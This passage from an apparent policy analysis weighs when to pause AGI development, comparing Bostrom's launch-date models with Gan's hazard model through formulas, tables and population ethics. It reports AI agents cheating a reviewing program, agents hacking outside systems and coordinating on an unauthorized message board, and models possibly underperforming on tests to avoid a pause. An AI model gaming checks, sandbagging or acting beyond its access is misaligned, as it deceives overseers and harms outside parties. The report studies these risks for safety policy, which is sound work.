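In the second row, the longer follow-up lengthens the pause by two years. In the third, the rate of progress declines along a curve that gives the same launch risk as Bostrom's stages after 0.3 and 6.3 years. The assumptions about the windfall are no more favorable, but without the sudden drop after 16 months, the best pause is twice as long.

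The starting risk matters because 50 percent is close to a tipping point. After the follow-up, the actual risk is 26.1 percent, just below the highest acceptable risk of 26.7 percent. If the starting risk were above about 51 percent, it would be worth continuing into the slow stage. Bostrom's table lists a pause of 1.3 years for a starting risk of 50 percent and 6.3 years for the next entry, 80 percent. Starting risks between the two give intermediate pauses.

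The last row may be the most important, because the correction to the death rate doesn't depend on any guess about safety research. With fewer people dying each year, progress of 5 percent a year is still worth waiting for, and the pause lasts through nearly all of the slow stage.

As in the basic model, the exact length of the pause matters little. In the original scenario 1, waiting 6.3 years instead of 1.3 lowers the value of the outcome by only about 3 percent and reduces the launch risk from 26 to 20 percent. Launching without a pause lowers the value by 31 percent. The model therefore supports pausing much more strongly than it supports keeping the pause short.

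### If death rates change when AGI arrives

The arrival of AGI could change how many people die during the pause. Bostrom considers two extremes. In one, the yearly death rate falls to 0.07 percent as soon as AGI exists, a rate he otherwise expects only after a successful launch. In the other, it doubles to 5 percent, perhaps because weaker AI systems have helped people build new weapons. The table gives the best pause length, in years, for scenario 1.

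| Starting risk | Death rate unchanged | Death rate collapses | Collapses, with a 1.5% discount rate | Death rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 6.3 | 14.9 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 6.3 | 18.0 | 33.8 | 2.6 |
| 95% | 6.3 | 24.7 | 41.2 | 5.0 |

When the starting risk is 50 percent, a collapse in mortality lengthens the pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years. Bostrom says the pause isn't much longer because safety work has slowed by then and the 3 percent discount rate still penalizes delay. That discount rate was already a stronger reason to hurry than a death rate of 2.5 percent. Halving the discount rate extends the pause to almost 15 years. Even if people stopped dying altogether, he adds, launching could eventually be best, provided that life afterward would be much better, people discount the future, and safety work keeps making appreciable progress.

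Doubling the death rate does not change the result for a starting risk of 50 percent, because the pause still ends when the follow-up does. It shortens the pause from 16 months to less than seven for a starting risk of 20 percent, and from over six years to under three for a starting risk of 80 percent.

Safety tests during the pause would let developers launch early after repeated passes and keep working after failures. In Bostrom's model, testing makes the average launch up to about two years earlier or later, depending on the scenario, and raises the value of the outcome by less than 4 percent.

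### Evidence on whether stronger models speed up safety work

The windfall depends on researchers learning much more from the actual system than from its predecessors, and on a more capable system being able to do much of the research itself. Two Anthropic studies from 2026 offer some evidence, mainly about the second condition. In both, Anthropic gave copies of its Claude models a research problem, tools to run experiments, and a forum for sharing results.

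Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an experiment from April on how well a strong model can learn from a weaker teacher. The setup stands in for people trying to supervise an AI more capable than themselves. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the teacher's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then closed 97 percent of it in five more days, for about $18,000. But Anthropic had deliberately chosen a problem with a single objective score, and noted that most alignment problems are much less neat. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the improvement was not statistically significant.

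The August study covered a wider range of problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in small open models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. The agents proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, checked the score and repeated the process. They reduced all ten kinds of misbehavior, closing between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score. The gains also appeared on tests the agents had never seen.

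The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven problems for which human researchers had proposed methods, taking 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair comparison. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the ability to make 150 attempts in two days is much of what a faster researcher would contribute during a pause.

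The closest parallel to the burst of safety progress Bostrom describes came when Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus after Anthropic's full training. As in Bostrom's scenario, researchers made rapid progress once they had the actual system, before its release. However, Sonnet was optimizing for the same automated audit that supplied the final score, and the audit covered only ten kinds of failure. Anthropic acknowledges that its production models can fail in other ways, and it did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

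Even if they did, closing 65 percent of a gap on an audit is very different from removing 65 percent of the launch risk. The studies therefore make a burst of progress more plausible, but they don't support Bostrom's figure of 70 percent a year or any other specific rate. They also mainly compare AI with people. A more direct test of the windfall would give the same safety problem to a weaker and a stronger model and measure how much sooner the stronger one solved it.

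The results are mixed on whether researchers need the actual system. In the August study, the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had trained. If methods generally carry over like this, researchers can do more of the work during the approach, and skipping that work is more harmful than the model's assumptions imply. The failure on Claude Sonnet 4 in April suggests the opposite, though Anthropic tried only one method and used simple scoring.

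Both studies also give reasons to expect an uneven burst. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when an AI works on its own for days, so each experiment would take far longer than half an hour. They fear that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability. They also cite Bowkis and colleagues' warning that mistakes can go unnoticed on problems where people have to judge the results. A pause might therefore begin with very quick progress on the failures that researchers can already measure and much slower progress on the rest.

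In August, a monitor also caught the AI researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance, but a few had tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, because the model's written reasoning still tends to reveal them, but it warns that future models' reasoning may not. Cheating would be more serious during a pause if the AGI whose safety was in doubt also did the research. Using a weaker, better understood model instead, as in the experiment with Sonnet and Opus, would reduce that danger but make the research slower.

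According to Anthropic's technical account of the April study, the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing good tests. If so, the value of the first months of a pause depends on whether trustworthy tests exist when the pause begins. Researchers can build many of these tests before AGI arrives, and rushing to AGI without leaving time for this would waste part of the pause's early benefit.

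## Whether the pause should start earlier

Bostrom recommends that the whole pause come after AGI exists. Gan calculates that a year's pause usually prevents more danger if it begins sooner, when AI can do all of a company's coding but can't yet outperform top experts. Their conclusions differ mainly because in Bostrom's model an AGI endangers humanity only when someone launches it, while in Gan's the danger grows with every advance and continues for as long as the AI exists.

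### How the danger builds up

In the AI Futures Project's example, these two milestones are 18 months apart at full speed, and Gan models that period. Progress accelerates in the model because computing power doubles every six months and AI gets better at AI research. After a year, AI has covered 29 percent of the distance between the milestones on Gan's capability scale. It covers the second half of that distance in the last three months.

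In the model, catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control. Its hazard is the chance that it happens in a given month if it hasn't already. The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of 11 percent. The AI Futures Project's example of a 75 percent risk at full speed corresponds to H = 1.386.

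State hazard is danger that accumulates for as long as a system of a given capability exists, because each month gives the system more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the danger from each advance to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it doesn't depend on how long the advance takes. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) credits the distinction to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. During a pause, step hazard stops but state hazard continues to accumulate.

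Safety research reduces both. Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock, S, that builds up over time and goes on protecting later, stronger models. The hazard in a given month is

(h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard of the current AI and k is the step hazard of each unit of progress, both before any safety knowledge. The hazard halves each time S grows by 0.69. In the scenario, safety research normally gets 5 percent of a company's computing power and adds 0.086 to S each month, which gives the 8.3 percent monthly reduction in later risk mentioned earlier.

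If safety research achieved nothing, a slowdown could make matters worse, because the world would spend longer with each dangerous system and still take the same steps. Gan tests a rule that limits computing power for capability research, stretching the 18 months to 30. The rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5 percentage points if safety research is useless.

### What a month of pause is worth

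A month of pause adds safety knowledge, which lowers all the hazard still to come. It also adds a month of exposure to the AI that already exists. If the company afterward resumes the same path, the net saving is

m × A − w

where m is the knowledge added in a month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. At the start, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. The later rows of the table are new calculations from Gan's formulas.

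| Month | Distance covered | Hazard still ahead | Hazard removed by a month of research | Hazard of standing still | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 6 | 10% | 1.344 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 |
| 12 | 29% | 1.229 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 49% | 1.048 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 75% | 0.661 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The saving turns negative at month 15.9. By then, keeping the existing AI running is dangerous, and less of the path remains that new knowledge could make safer.

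Companies can learn faster during a pause if they move computing power from capability research to safety research. Safety research then gets 11 times its usual share, but Gan assumes diminishing returns, so knowledge grows only 2.16 times as fast. A 12-month pause of this kind at the start cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. According to new calculations, the same pause would leave a risk of 19 percent if it began in month 6, 31 percent in month 12 and 50 percent in month 15. If it began in month 17, it would raise the risk to 81 percent.

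What companies do during the pause matters as much as when it starts. The AI Futures Project's simplest option is to make them spend all their computing power on serving customers. In Gan's simulations, a year of this lowers the risk by only 12 points, compared with 55 for a year that includes safety research, even when each pause starts at its best date. (The figure is 55 here and 60 above because in these simulations companies develop AI faster after the pause.)

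Gan doesn't count the people who die of ordinary causes during the pause. At present death rates they are about 0.75 percent of the population, which is small compared with a 60-point fall in risk. It would still be comparatively small if the full-speed risk were only 10 percent, because a year's pause at the start would lower that risk to about 1 percent if safety research were just as productive.

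These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's illustrative numbers, not on measurements. Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), calls it a modeling assumption that a year's pause alone would cut the risk to 40 percent. Gan also chose to split the risk equally between state and step hazard.

An early pause can lower the total risk even if safety research is much less productive than the scenario assumes. At the start, there is so little danger during a pause that research only has to remove 0.2 percent of later hazard a month for the pause to lower the total risk. In month 15, it would have to remove about 5 percent a month. Both thresholds are new calculations that keep the danger at full speed unchanged. If nobody knows how productive safety research is, pausing early is therefore the safer choice.

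### When a later start is better

The analysis so far is based on the assumptions that a month of safety research is equally productive whenever it is done and that everything learned remains useful. Gan relaxes both assumptions. In the table, each pause lasts 12 months and includes the extra safety research.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
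|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Triples | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Triples | Half | Month 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting is clearly worthwhile only if research improves over time and some earlier knowledge becomes useless. When all knowledge carries over, a year of research at the start already removes 89 percent of the later hazard, so better research later can remove little more. If half the knowledge becomes useless along the way, later research protects the strongest systems better. Even then, starting at once adds only 3 points of risk, and by month 9.2 AI has covered less than a fifth of the distance to top-expert performance.

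The result is less clear-cut if AI develops more slowly. With 36 months between the milestones instead of 18, losing half the early knowledge alone moves the best start to month 21.3, although waiting until then lowers the risk by only about 1 point. If productivity also triples, the best start is month 26.1, and waiting lowers the risk by 6 points.

The best start time also depends on the length of the pause. The pauses Bostrom finds best are often much shorter than a year, and a short pause leaves more room for better research to help. A new calculation puts the best start at around month 10 or 11 if the pause lasts one month and productivity triples, even if all knowledge carries over. But starting then is only about half a point better than starting at once.

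The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late, when stronger AI can help with the work. It objects to fixed limits on computing power for research because they add most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak. On Gan's assumptions, stronger AI would have to more than triple research productivity to justify waiting, unless early knowledge also lost much of its value. Anthropic's experiments, described in the previous section, give conflicting evidence on how well such knowledge carries over.

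### Promising low risk and a short delay

A regulator might want to promise that the monthly hazard will never exceed a fixed ceiling and, to keep a foreign rival from overtaking, that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late. Gan asks when the regulator can keep both promises. In the scenario, the ceiling is about 0.049 a month for three companies together, or 1.6 percent each, which is close to the AI Futures Project's example of 1 percent.

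Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final AI would be 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. Even if companies put all their computing power into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the learning takes at least 17.2 months. Development may take at most 30 months, the original 18 plus a year's delay. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes, the learning takes longer than 30 months, and no rule can both keep the hazard under the ceiling and limit the delay to a year.

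That minimum is too optimistic because it leaves no computing power for developing AI. Gan's workable plan is to spend a year on safety research alone and then follow the original development path a year late. Computing power will have quadrupled by then, so development will need only an eighth of it, and the rest can go to safety. The plan satisfies both promises if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't show whether any plan would work.

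Customers would receive no AI services for 30 months. Gan puts the loss at 13 percent of the value of those services over five years, a modest share only because the services become much more valuable later. The plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe if productivity is at the 0.69 limit, and 2 percent if it is as high as the scenario assumes. A regulator who could rule out productivity below the assumed level could choose a plan with 7.5 months of initial learning, which would reduce the five-year loss to 4 percent. Customers would still lose about half the services' value over the first two years.

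The year-long pause cuts the total risk to 15 percent but still exceeds the ceiling on monthly hazard. When development resumes, safety research drops back to its usual 5 percent of computing power, and by the final month the hazard is more than twice the ceiling.

The ceiling has the opposite weakness, since it limits monthly risk but not total risk. A hazard just below the ceiling for 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. If research is half as productive as assumed but the full-speed risk is still 75 percent, Gan's method of enforcing the ceiling takes 25 months of delay and raises the total risk to 82 percent, because companies stay under the monthly limit but spend much longer near it. A regulator who caps monthly risk therefore needs to cap total risk as well.

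### Whether a finished system is safe to hold

Gan's early pause begins when AI can already do all of a company's software engineering. That is not early by Bostrom's standards, since the approach to AGI in his scenarios can last up to twenty years. If Bostrom's AGI arrives at about the end of Gan's period, Gan and Bostrom disagree about where to put a pause within roughly the last year and a half before AGI. Neither model supports stopping many years before AI becomes dangerous.

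Gan's formula also shows why Gan and Bostrom disagree about that last stretch. In Bostrom's basic model, an AGI poses a danger only when it is launched, so w includes only ordinary deaths, and A doesn't shrink as the launch approaches. The value of a month then depends mostly on m, which is highest during the safety windfall, just after AGI arrives. In Gan's model, w rises and A shrinks, and research would have to become much more productive to make up for both.

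The danger of holding the system matters most for a late pause. Of the 81 percent risk when a year's pause begins in month 17, most comes from the pause itself, which carries a 58 percent chance of catastrophe. If the pause added no such danger, the total would be 55 percent. For a pause at the start, removing that danger would lower the risk by only 1 point. (All of these are new calculations.)

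The two models also describe different kinds of pause. In Gan's model, companies stop improving their AI but keep selling access to it, while in Bostrom's, the AGI is confined and only researchers use it. A confined system should be safer, so Gan's figures may overstate the danger of Bostrom's pause.

But companies don't confine their unreleased models very strictly. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a public release. Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available internally at least six weeks before announcing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that developers often use versions trained to comply with any request. Some internal systems can also change experimental code, start training runs, or direct other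 AI systems with little human oversight.

Several incidents in 2026 showed that AI can do harm before its release. In the attack mentioned at the start of this report, OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated through an unauthorized message board. Anthropic then searched its own records. Axios's *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that three Anthropic models had broken into the systems of three organizations, including a research model that Anthropic never intended to release. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed a configuration error that had left a test environment connected to the internet. It also described a separate test by the UK AI Security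 Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

These incidents are a reason not to treat an undeployed system as harmless, but they don't show how large the state hazard is. The intrusions were far from a loss of human control. The Anthropic models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards so that evaluators could measure their capabilities. Developers can also correct a faulty connection. A company holding an AGI would presumably take more care, but an AGI would be better at finding mistakes in its confinement than the 2026 models were.

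The incidents also happened during safety testing, the kind of work that is supposed to make a late pause so productive. A company could remove most of the danger by switching the AGI off, though someone could still steal it. But researchers would learn little from it while it was off. To get the windfall, they have to run the system, test its most dangerous abilities and perhaps let it do research, all of which give it chances to cause harm.

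Better confinement would therefore make a late pause more attractive. If it cut the hazard during a pause to a tenth of Gan's figure, a month of pause at the usual rate of learning would remain worthwhile until about month 17.5 instead of 15.9. Companies would have to build and test that confinement before the dangerous system existed.

### Recognizing the threshold in time

Both plans require someone to notice when AI has reached the right level. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive slowing should begin roughly when AI automates coding, which it defines as the point when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. No company is likely to face that choice, so outsiders would have to infer from other evidence what companies would choose. The group warns that by the time people agree AI has reached this milestone, it may already have passed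 more dangerous ones.

A late pause leaves less room for error. In Gan's scenario, a government that plans to start a year-long pause at month 0 but takes six months to recognize the milestone ends up with a 19 percent risk instead of 15 percent. A government that plans to start at month 15 but acts two months late ends up with an 81 percent risk instead of 50 percent. AI covers about a quarter of the whole distance in those two months, so even a short dispute over test results could use up the time.

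Developers have been slow to notice some problems with their own models. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 test records in July 2026, but the automated search missed some, and the company did not find out until August that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside system in January. Regular measurements would probably reveal rising capability sooner than Anthropic found the break-in. But a seven-month lag would be disastrous in the scenario, because AI covers three quarters of the distance in the last seven months.

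Governments know less about internal models than the developers do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that policymakers and the public see too little of how companies use these models to measure the risks. New laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice for AI require developers to report on these risks. The reports would help a government recognize the threshold only if they arrived often enough. A company that expected a pause might also have a reason to make its AI do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on AI research tasks and by checking the company's work for signs of deliberate underperformance.

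An alarming event could also trigger the pause. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. More capable systems might hide what they are doing, or the next failure might be too serious to serve as a warning.

A rule could also slow development without anyone having to identify the threshold. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing companies to do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The faster AI improves, the further those models lag behind the newest ones, so the rule slows development most when progress is fastest. But this means most of the delay comes late, when Gan's state hazard is highest. In the simulations, a version strict enough to cause a year's delay lowers the risk by only 7 points, and if safety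 research achieves nothing, it raises the risk by 17.

The pause could also start before the evidence is clear. In August 2026, members of the AI Futures Project disagreed about whether aggressive slowing should begin at once. Some thought it clearly beneficial, others neutral or only slightly good. They all supported a moderate trial, because auditors and officials would learn how to run a stricter system before they needed one.

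## Counting future generations and consent

In Bostrom's models of the best launch date, the loss from a failed launch includes only the about 8 billion lives it cuts short. On the impersonal view, the loss also includes everyone who might have lived afterward. Ordinary deaths during a delay then matter much less, because later generations can still be born. The best delay can become several times longer, and in some cases exceeds a human lifetime.

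### Ten million years for one point of risk

Bostrom put safety ahead of speed in *Astronomical Waste*, but he began with an apparent argument for haste. He supposed that an advanced civilization could settle our galactic supercluster, which has about 10¹³ stars. If each star supported ten billion people, every second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion lives. If the inhabitants were simulated minds on star-powered computers, the figure would be about 10²⁹ lives a second. A utilitarian, who wants as much wellbeing as possible, seems to have an overwhelming reason to hurry.

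But extinction would lose all of those lives, whereas a delay loses only the first few. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades. If the good future lasts a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of it, while lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth. One point is therefore worth ten million years of delay. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of everything else. (By "astronomical waste" Bostrom meant the loss from delay, though many writers now use the phrase for the loss from extinction.)

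At that exchange rate, a year of delay is worthwhile if it removes more than a ten-millionth of a percentage point of risk. For people now alive, it has to remove about 0.6 percentage points when the launch risk is 20 percent. Bostrom thought the argument would also persuade people who value relationships, character or beauty as well as wellbeing, provided they think that more of these things is better and that these things don't matter less if they come later.

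The 2003 paper also briefly discusses the person-affecting view. If nobody now alive could live long enough to enjoy the distant future, extinction would take about 40 years from each person. Bostrom considered that a disaster on the scale of poverty or hunger, very important but not more important than everything else. But he thought there was at least a 1 percent chance that some people would live that long. Someone who holds the person-affecting view would then have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, and would care more about speed than a utilitarian who counts everyone. The 2026 paper quantifies this tradeoff. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's 2014 book, also lists the point that the person-affecting perspective favors speed.

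### The best delay for humanity as a whole

The exchange rate alone can't give a launch date, because it leaves out other catastrophes that might end humanity during the delay. Damon Binder's 2021 model includes them. He assumes that a successful launch ends all existential risk and that the only goal is to reach that point. If h is the background existential risk per year and p(t) is the launch risk after t years, the chance of reaching a good future is

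e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t))

The first factor is the chance that humanity survives the wait, and it falls by a proportion h each year. The second is the chance that the launch succeeds, and it rises as safety work continues. Waiting helps as long as the second factor grows by a larger proportion each year than the first one shrinks. If safety work lowers the launch risk at the constant rate r, the chance of success grows by r × p a year, so waiting stops being worthwhile when

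r × p = h × (1 − p)

which gives a launch risk of

p = h / (h + r)

This is the formula for people now alive, with background existential risk in place of the death rate. Apart from a small correction for the years people live while they wait, that rate is the only difference between the two moral views. The death rate is 0.75 percent a year and rising, or 2.5 percent in Bostrom's version. Binder's example uses a background existential risk of 0.1 percent, as Carlsmith does, and Ord's estimates for everything except AI come to about 0.08 percent.

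The earlier example assumed a 50 percent launch risk today, with 10 percent of the remaining risk removed each year. In that case, the best wait for humanity is about 38 years, which lowers the risk at launch to 0.9 percent. For people now alive, Bostrom's answer was a wait of 9.4 years and a launch risk of 19 percent. The table compares the two goals for several lengths of delay. Its figures and all those below for the impersonal view are new calculations. The last column uses the more realistic death rate, which starts at 0.75 percent and rises.

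| Wait | Launch risk | Chance that humanity survives the wait and the launch | Chance that a person now alive does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 9.4 years | 19% | 81% | 75% |
| 15 years | 10% | 88% | 77% |
| 20 years | 6% | 92% | 75% |
| 38 years | 0.9% | 95% | 53% |
| 60 years | 0.1% | 94% | 19% |

Waiting 38 years instead of 15 raises humanity's chance of a good outcome by 7 percentage points but lowers the chance for a person alive today by 24 points. The longer wait is a bad choice if only present people count, but a very good one if future people also count and vastly outnumber them.

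The case for a long wait holds even if humanity's future is much shorter than a billion years. Harris's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad explains the paper's argument that reducing existential risk is less valuable when the risks are severe, because if humanity escapes one danger, another may soon end it. Suppose a background risk of 0.1 percent a year continued even after a successful launch. Humanity could then expect about another thousand years, and removing one percentage point of risk would be worth ten years of delay instead of ten million. But to be worthwhile, each year of delay would still have to remove only a tenth of a percentage point, as in Binder's model. As long as life after launch was much better than life before it, the best wait would still be about 38 years.

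Valuing the future less simply because it is later, at a discount rate of 1.5 percent a year, shortens the wait from 38 years to about 13. Utilitarians commonly reject this kind of discounting, as Bostrom notes, because it makes a person's life count for less based only on when they live.

Binder's model also gives an awkward result in an extreme case. If safety work achieves nothing, the model's optimal choice is to launch superintelligence at once, even at a risk of 99 percent. Background risk will eventually end humanity unless it falls toward zero, so any chance of escaping it is better than none. But at a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity would last another thousand years on average without superintelligence, and the model gives those years no value. Someone who values them, or who thinks people could make the world safer by other means, has no reason to accept the gamble.

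### Why diminishing returns don't guarantee a short pause

In Bostrom's scenario 1, safety progress falls in stages from 70 percent a year to 2 percent. The best pause is 1.3 years for people now alive and, with a background risk of 0.1 percent, about 78 years for humanity as a whole.

Even very slow progress is worth waiting for when waiting does little harm. After 6.3 years the launch risk is 20 percent, so another year of work at the slowest rate lowers it by 0.4 percentage points. Background risk during that year lowers the chance of a good future by about 0.08 points, a fifth as much. For people now alive, deaths during that year would be equivalent to a loss of about 0.75 points, which is more than the work gains, so the wait would not be worthwhile.

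Diminishing returns therefore ensure that a best date exists, but not that it comes soon. The table shows how the best delay depends on background risk.

| Background existential risk per year | Equivalent chance per century | Best wait with steady 10% progress | Best pause in scenario 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 0.3% | 71 years | 250 years |
| 0.1% | 10% | 38 years | 78 years |
| 0.3% | 26% | 27 years | 28 years |
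| 0.5% | 39% | 23 years | 7.2 years |
| 1% | 63% | 17 years | 6.3 years |
| 2% | 86% | 11 years | 1.3 years |

The first row is McAleese's total for natural disasters, nuclear war and climate change. The best pause in scenario 1 falls to about seven years only if background risk is about six times as high as Ord's estimates for everything except AI. It falls to Bostrom's 1.3 years only if the risk is nearly 2 percent a year.

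That may be plausible during a late pause. Ord's estimates describe a world without AGI, but in scenario 1 a company already has an AGI that might escape or be stolen. Weaker systems could meanwhile help people build weapons. If these dangers added 1 or 2 percentage points a year to the background risk, someone who cared only about humanity's survival would also want a pause of a few years at most. They would have an even better reason to stop development before the dangerous system existed, or to switch it off, since either would keep the background risk low and let the pause last longer.

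A short pause can also be best if safety work nearly stops making progress. With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, launching after 6.3 years is worthwhile if further work would remove less than about 0.4 percent of the remaining risk a year. Humanity would then accept a one-in-five chance of extinction because waiting no longer helped, but it would need to be confident that progress had stopped for good. If fifty years of failure ended in a breakthrough that cut the launch risk from 20 percent to below 16 percent, the wait would have been worthwhile for humanity, even though most people now alive would have died by then. Slow projects such as enhancing human intelligence are therefore much more attractive on the impersonal view than on a view that counts only people now alive.

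The impersonal view also weakens the case for hurrying to AGI. In scenario 5, AGI is ten years away and safety work removes 5 percent of the risk each year until then. If developers skip those ten years, humanity's best launch date is 78 years away. If they don't, it is 63 years away, at the same launch risk of just under 5 percent, because ten years of work at 5 percent replace 25 years of much slower work after the windfall. Delaying the launch once AGI is reached ("slow to berth") is good advice on either view, but in this model hurrying to AGI ("swift to harbor") makes sense only for people who hope to live to see the launch.

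### Risk that comes with time and risk that comes with progress

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) ask a related question about technology in general. They criticize earlier studies for assuming that the world would be perfectly safe if technology stood still. If dangerous technologies already exist, further progress can lower risk by bringing protective inventions sooner and by making people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the second effect a Kuznets curve, after the idea that pollution first rises and then falls as a country grows richer. They find that the growth rate that minimizes existential risk is typically above zero and may be high.

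The result depends on the balance between state hazard and step hazard, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call state risk and transition risk. Moving faster reduces state hazard because humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage. It leaves step hazard unchanged if the same experiments happen sooner and each carries a fixed danger, but raises it if rushing makes each experiment more dangerous.

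For a simple example, let v be the speed of progress, with today's speed equal to 1. State risk is a per year, and the risk from progress is k × v² per year, so doubling the speed quadruples it. Covering a fixed distance D takes D/v years, and the total risk is

(a × D / v) + (k × v × D)

This is lowest when v = √(a/k). If the risk from progress is now four times the state risk, the safest speed is half of today's. If the two are equal, today's speed is the safest. Stopping forever is never safest while a is above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach the same conclusion about the risk-minimizing growth rate in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026): "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive."

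This is a good argument against a permanent halt, but it has much less force against a bounded pause. If state risk is 0.1 percent a year, a five-year pause adds about half a percentage point, and safety work could easily reduce risk by more than that. In the 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that acceleration usually lowers total risk, but they consider speeding up every technology together. Pausing more capable AI while safety research and medicine continue would change the order in which technologies arrive, as McAleese recommends.

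The result favoring acceleration also depends on governments responding sensibly as people grow richer. In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that faster growth can raise risk if policy fails badly enough. Someone who thinks competition between AI companies already keeps safety spending too low could therefore accept the theory and still want AI to slow down.

### What people value besides more years of life

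Haggstrom was angry that Bostrom published only the person-affecting analysis and left the impersonal view for later. He considers Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* and similar papers part of the foundation of longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to the distant future. He calls the postponement "a deniability clause" because he thinks it lets Bostrom disown reckless recommendations as mere results of a calculation, while readers see one of the best-known authors on AI risk arguing for speed. Haggstrom holds Bostrom responsible for both what he publishes now and what he postpones, especially since a catastrophe might come before the impersonal analysis does.

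Bostrom says he originally planned to include the impersonal analysis but dropped it to keep the paper from getting even longer, and adds that it "might never get done". In reply to similar criticism, he said that several of his earlier papers mainly considered the impersonal view, and that philosophers often work out what follows from one position at a time. He treats the person-affecting view as only one possible part of a more complicated view, or as one party in a "moral parliament" where several ethical theories have votes.

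That is a fair defense of the method, but moving from one view to the other changes the best delay from 9.4 years to 38 in the basic case and from 1.3 to 78 in scenario 1. Discounting, better quality of life and risk aversion, which the paper examines at length, change the answer far less in the 50 percent case. Readers who want policy advice need to know that the choice between these views, which the paper omits, matters more than most of the choices it includes.

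Another objection is that even if only people now alive count, they care about more than years of life. In a comment on Bostrom's paper, Jan Kulveit pointed out that people also want to live in a world they understand, and want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Another commenter complained that in the models, dying at eighty while humanity continues is no better than dying at eighty as one of the last humans. Others doubted that everyone wants what superintelligence might offer. One wrote that many religious and conservative people find the pursuit of immortality repellent.

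Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He repeated his point that concern for parents offsets concern for children, and added that AI could help people understand the world better. He conceded that he had "lamely" set aside the analysis needed to account for the wish that humanity should survive. That wish is the most important of the three preferences because hardly anyone has an opposite wish that would offset it, so the argument about parents and children doesn't apply.

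We can estimate how much that wish would change the best launch date. In the basic case, with the realistic death rate, someone who cares only about their own survival should want to wait about 15 years. Someone who cares equally about their own survival and humanity's should want to wait about 19 years, and someone who cares nine times as much about humanity's should want to wait 29. In scenario 1, the last two people should want pauses of 6.3 and 34 years. People with fairly ordinary concern for humanity would wait somewhat longer than Bostrom's models suggest, and only those who care far more about humanity than about themselves would wait for decades.

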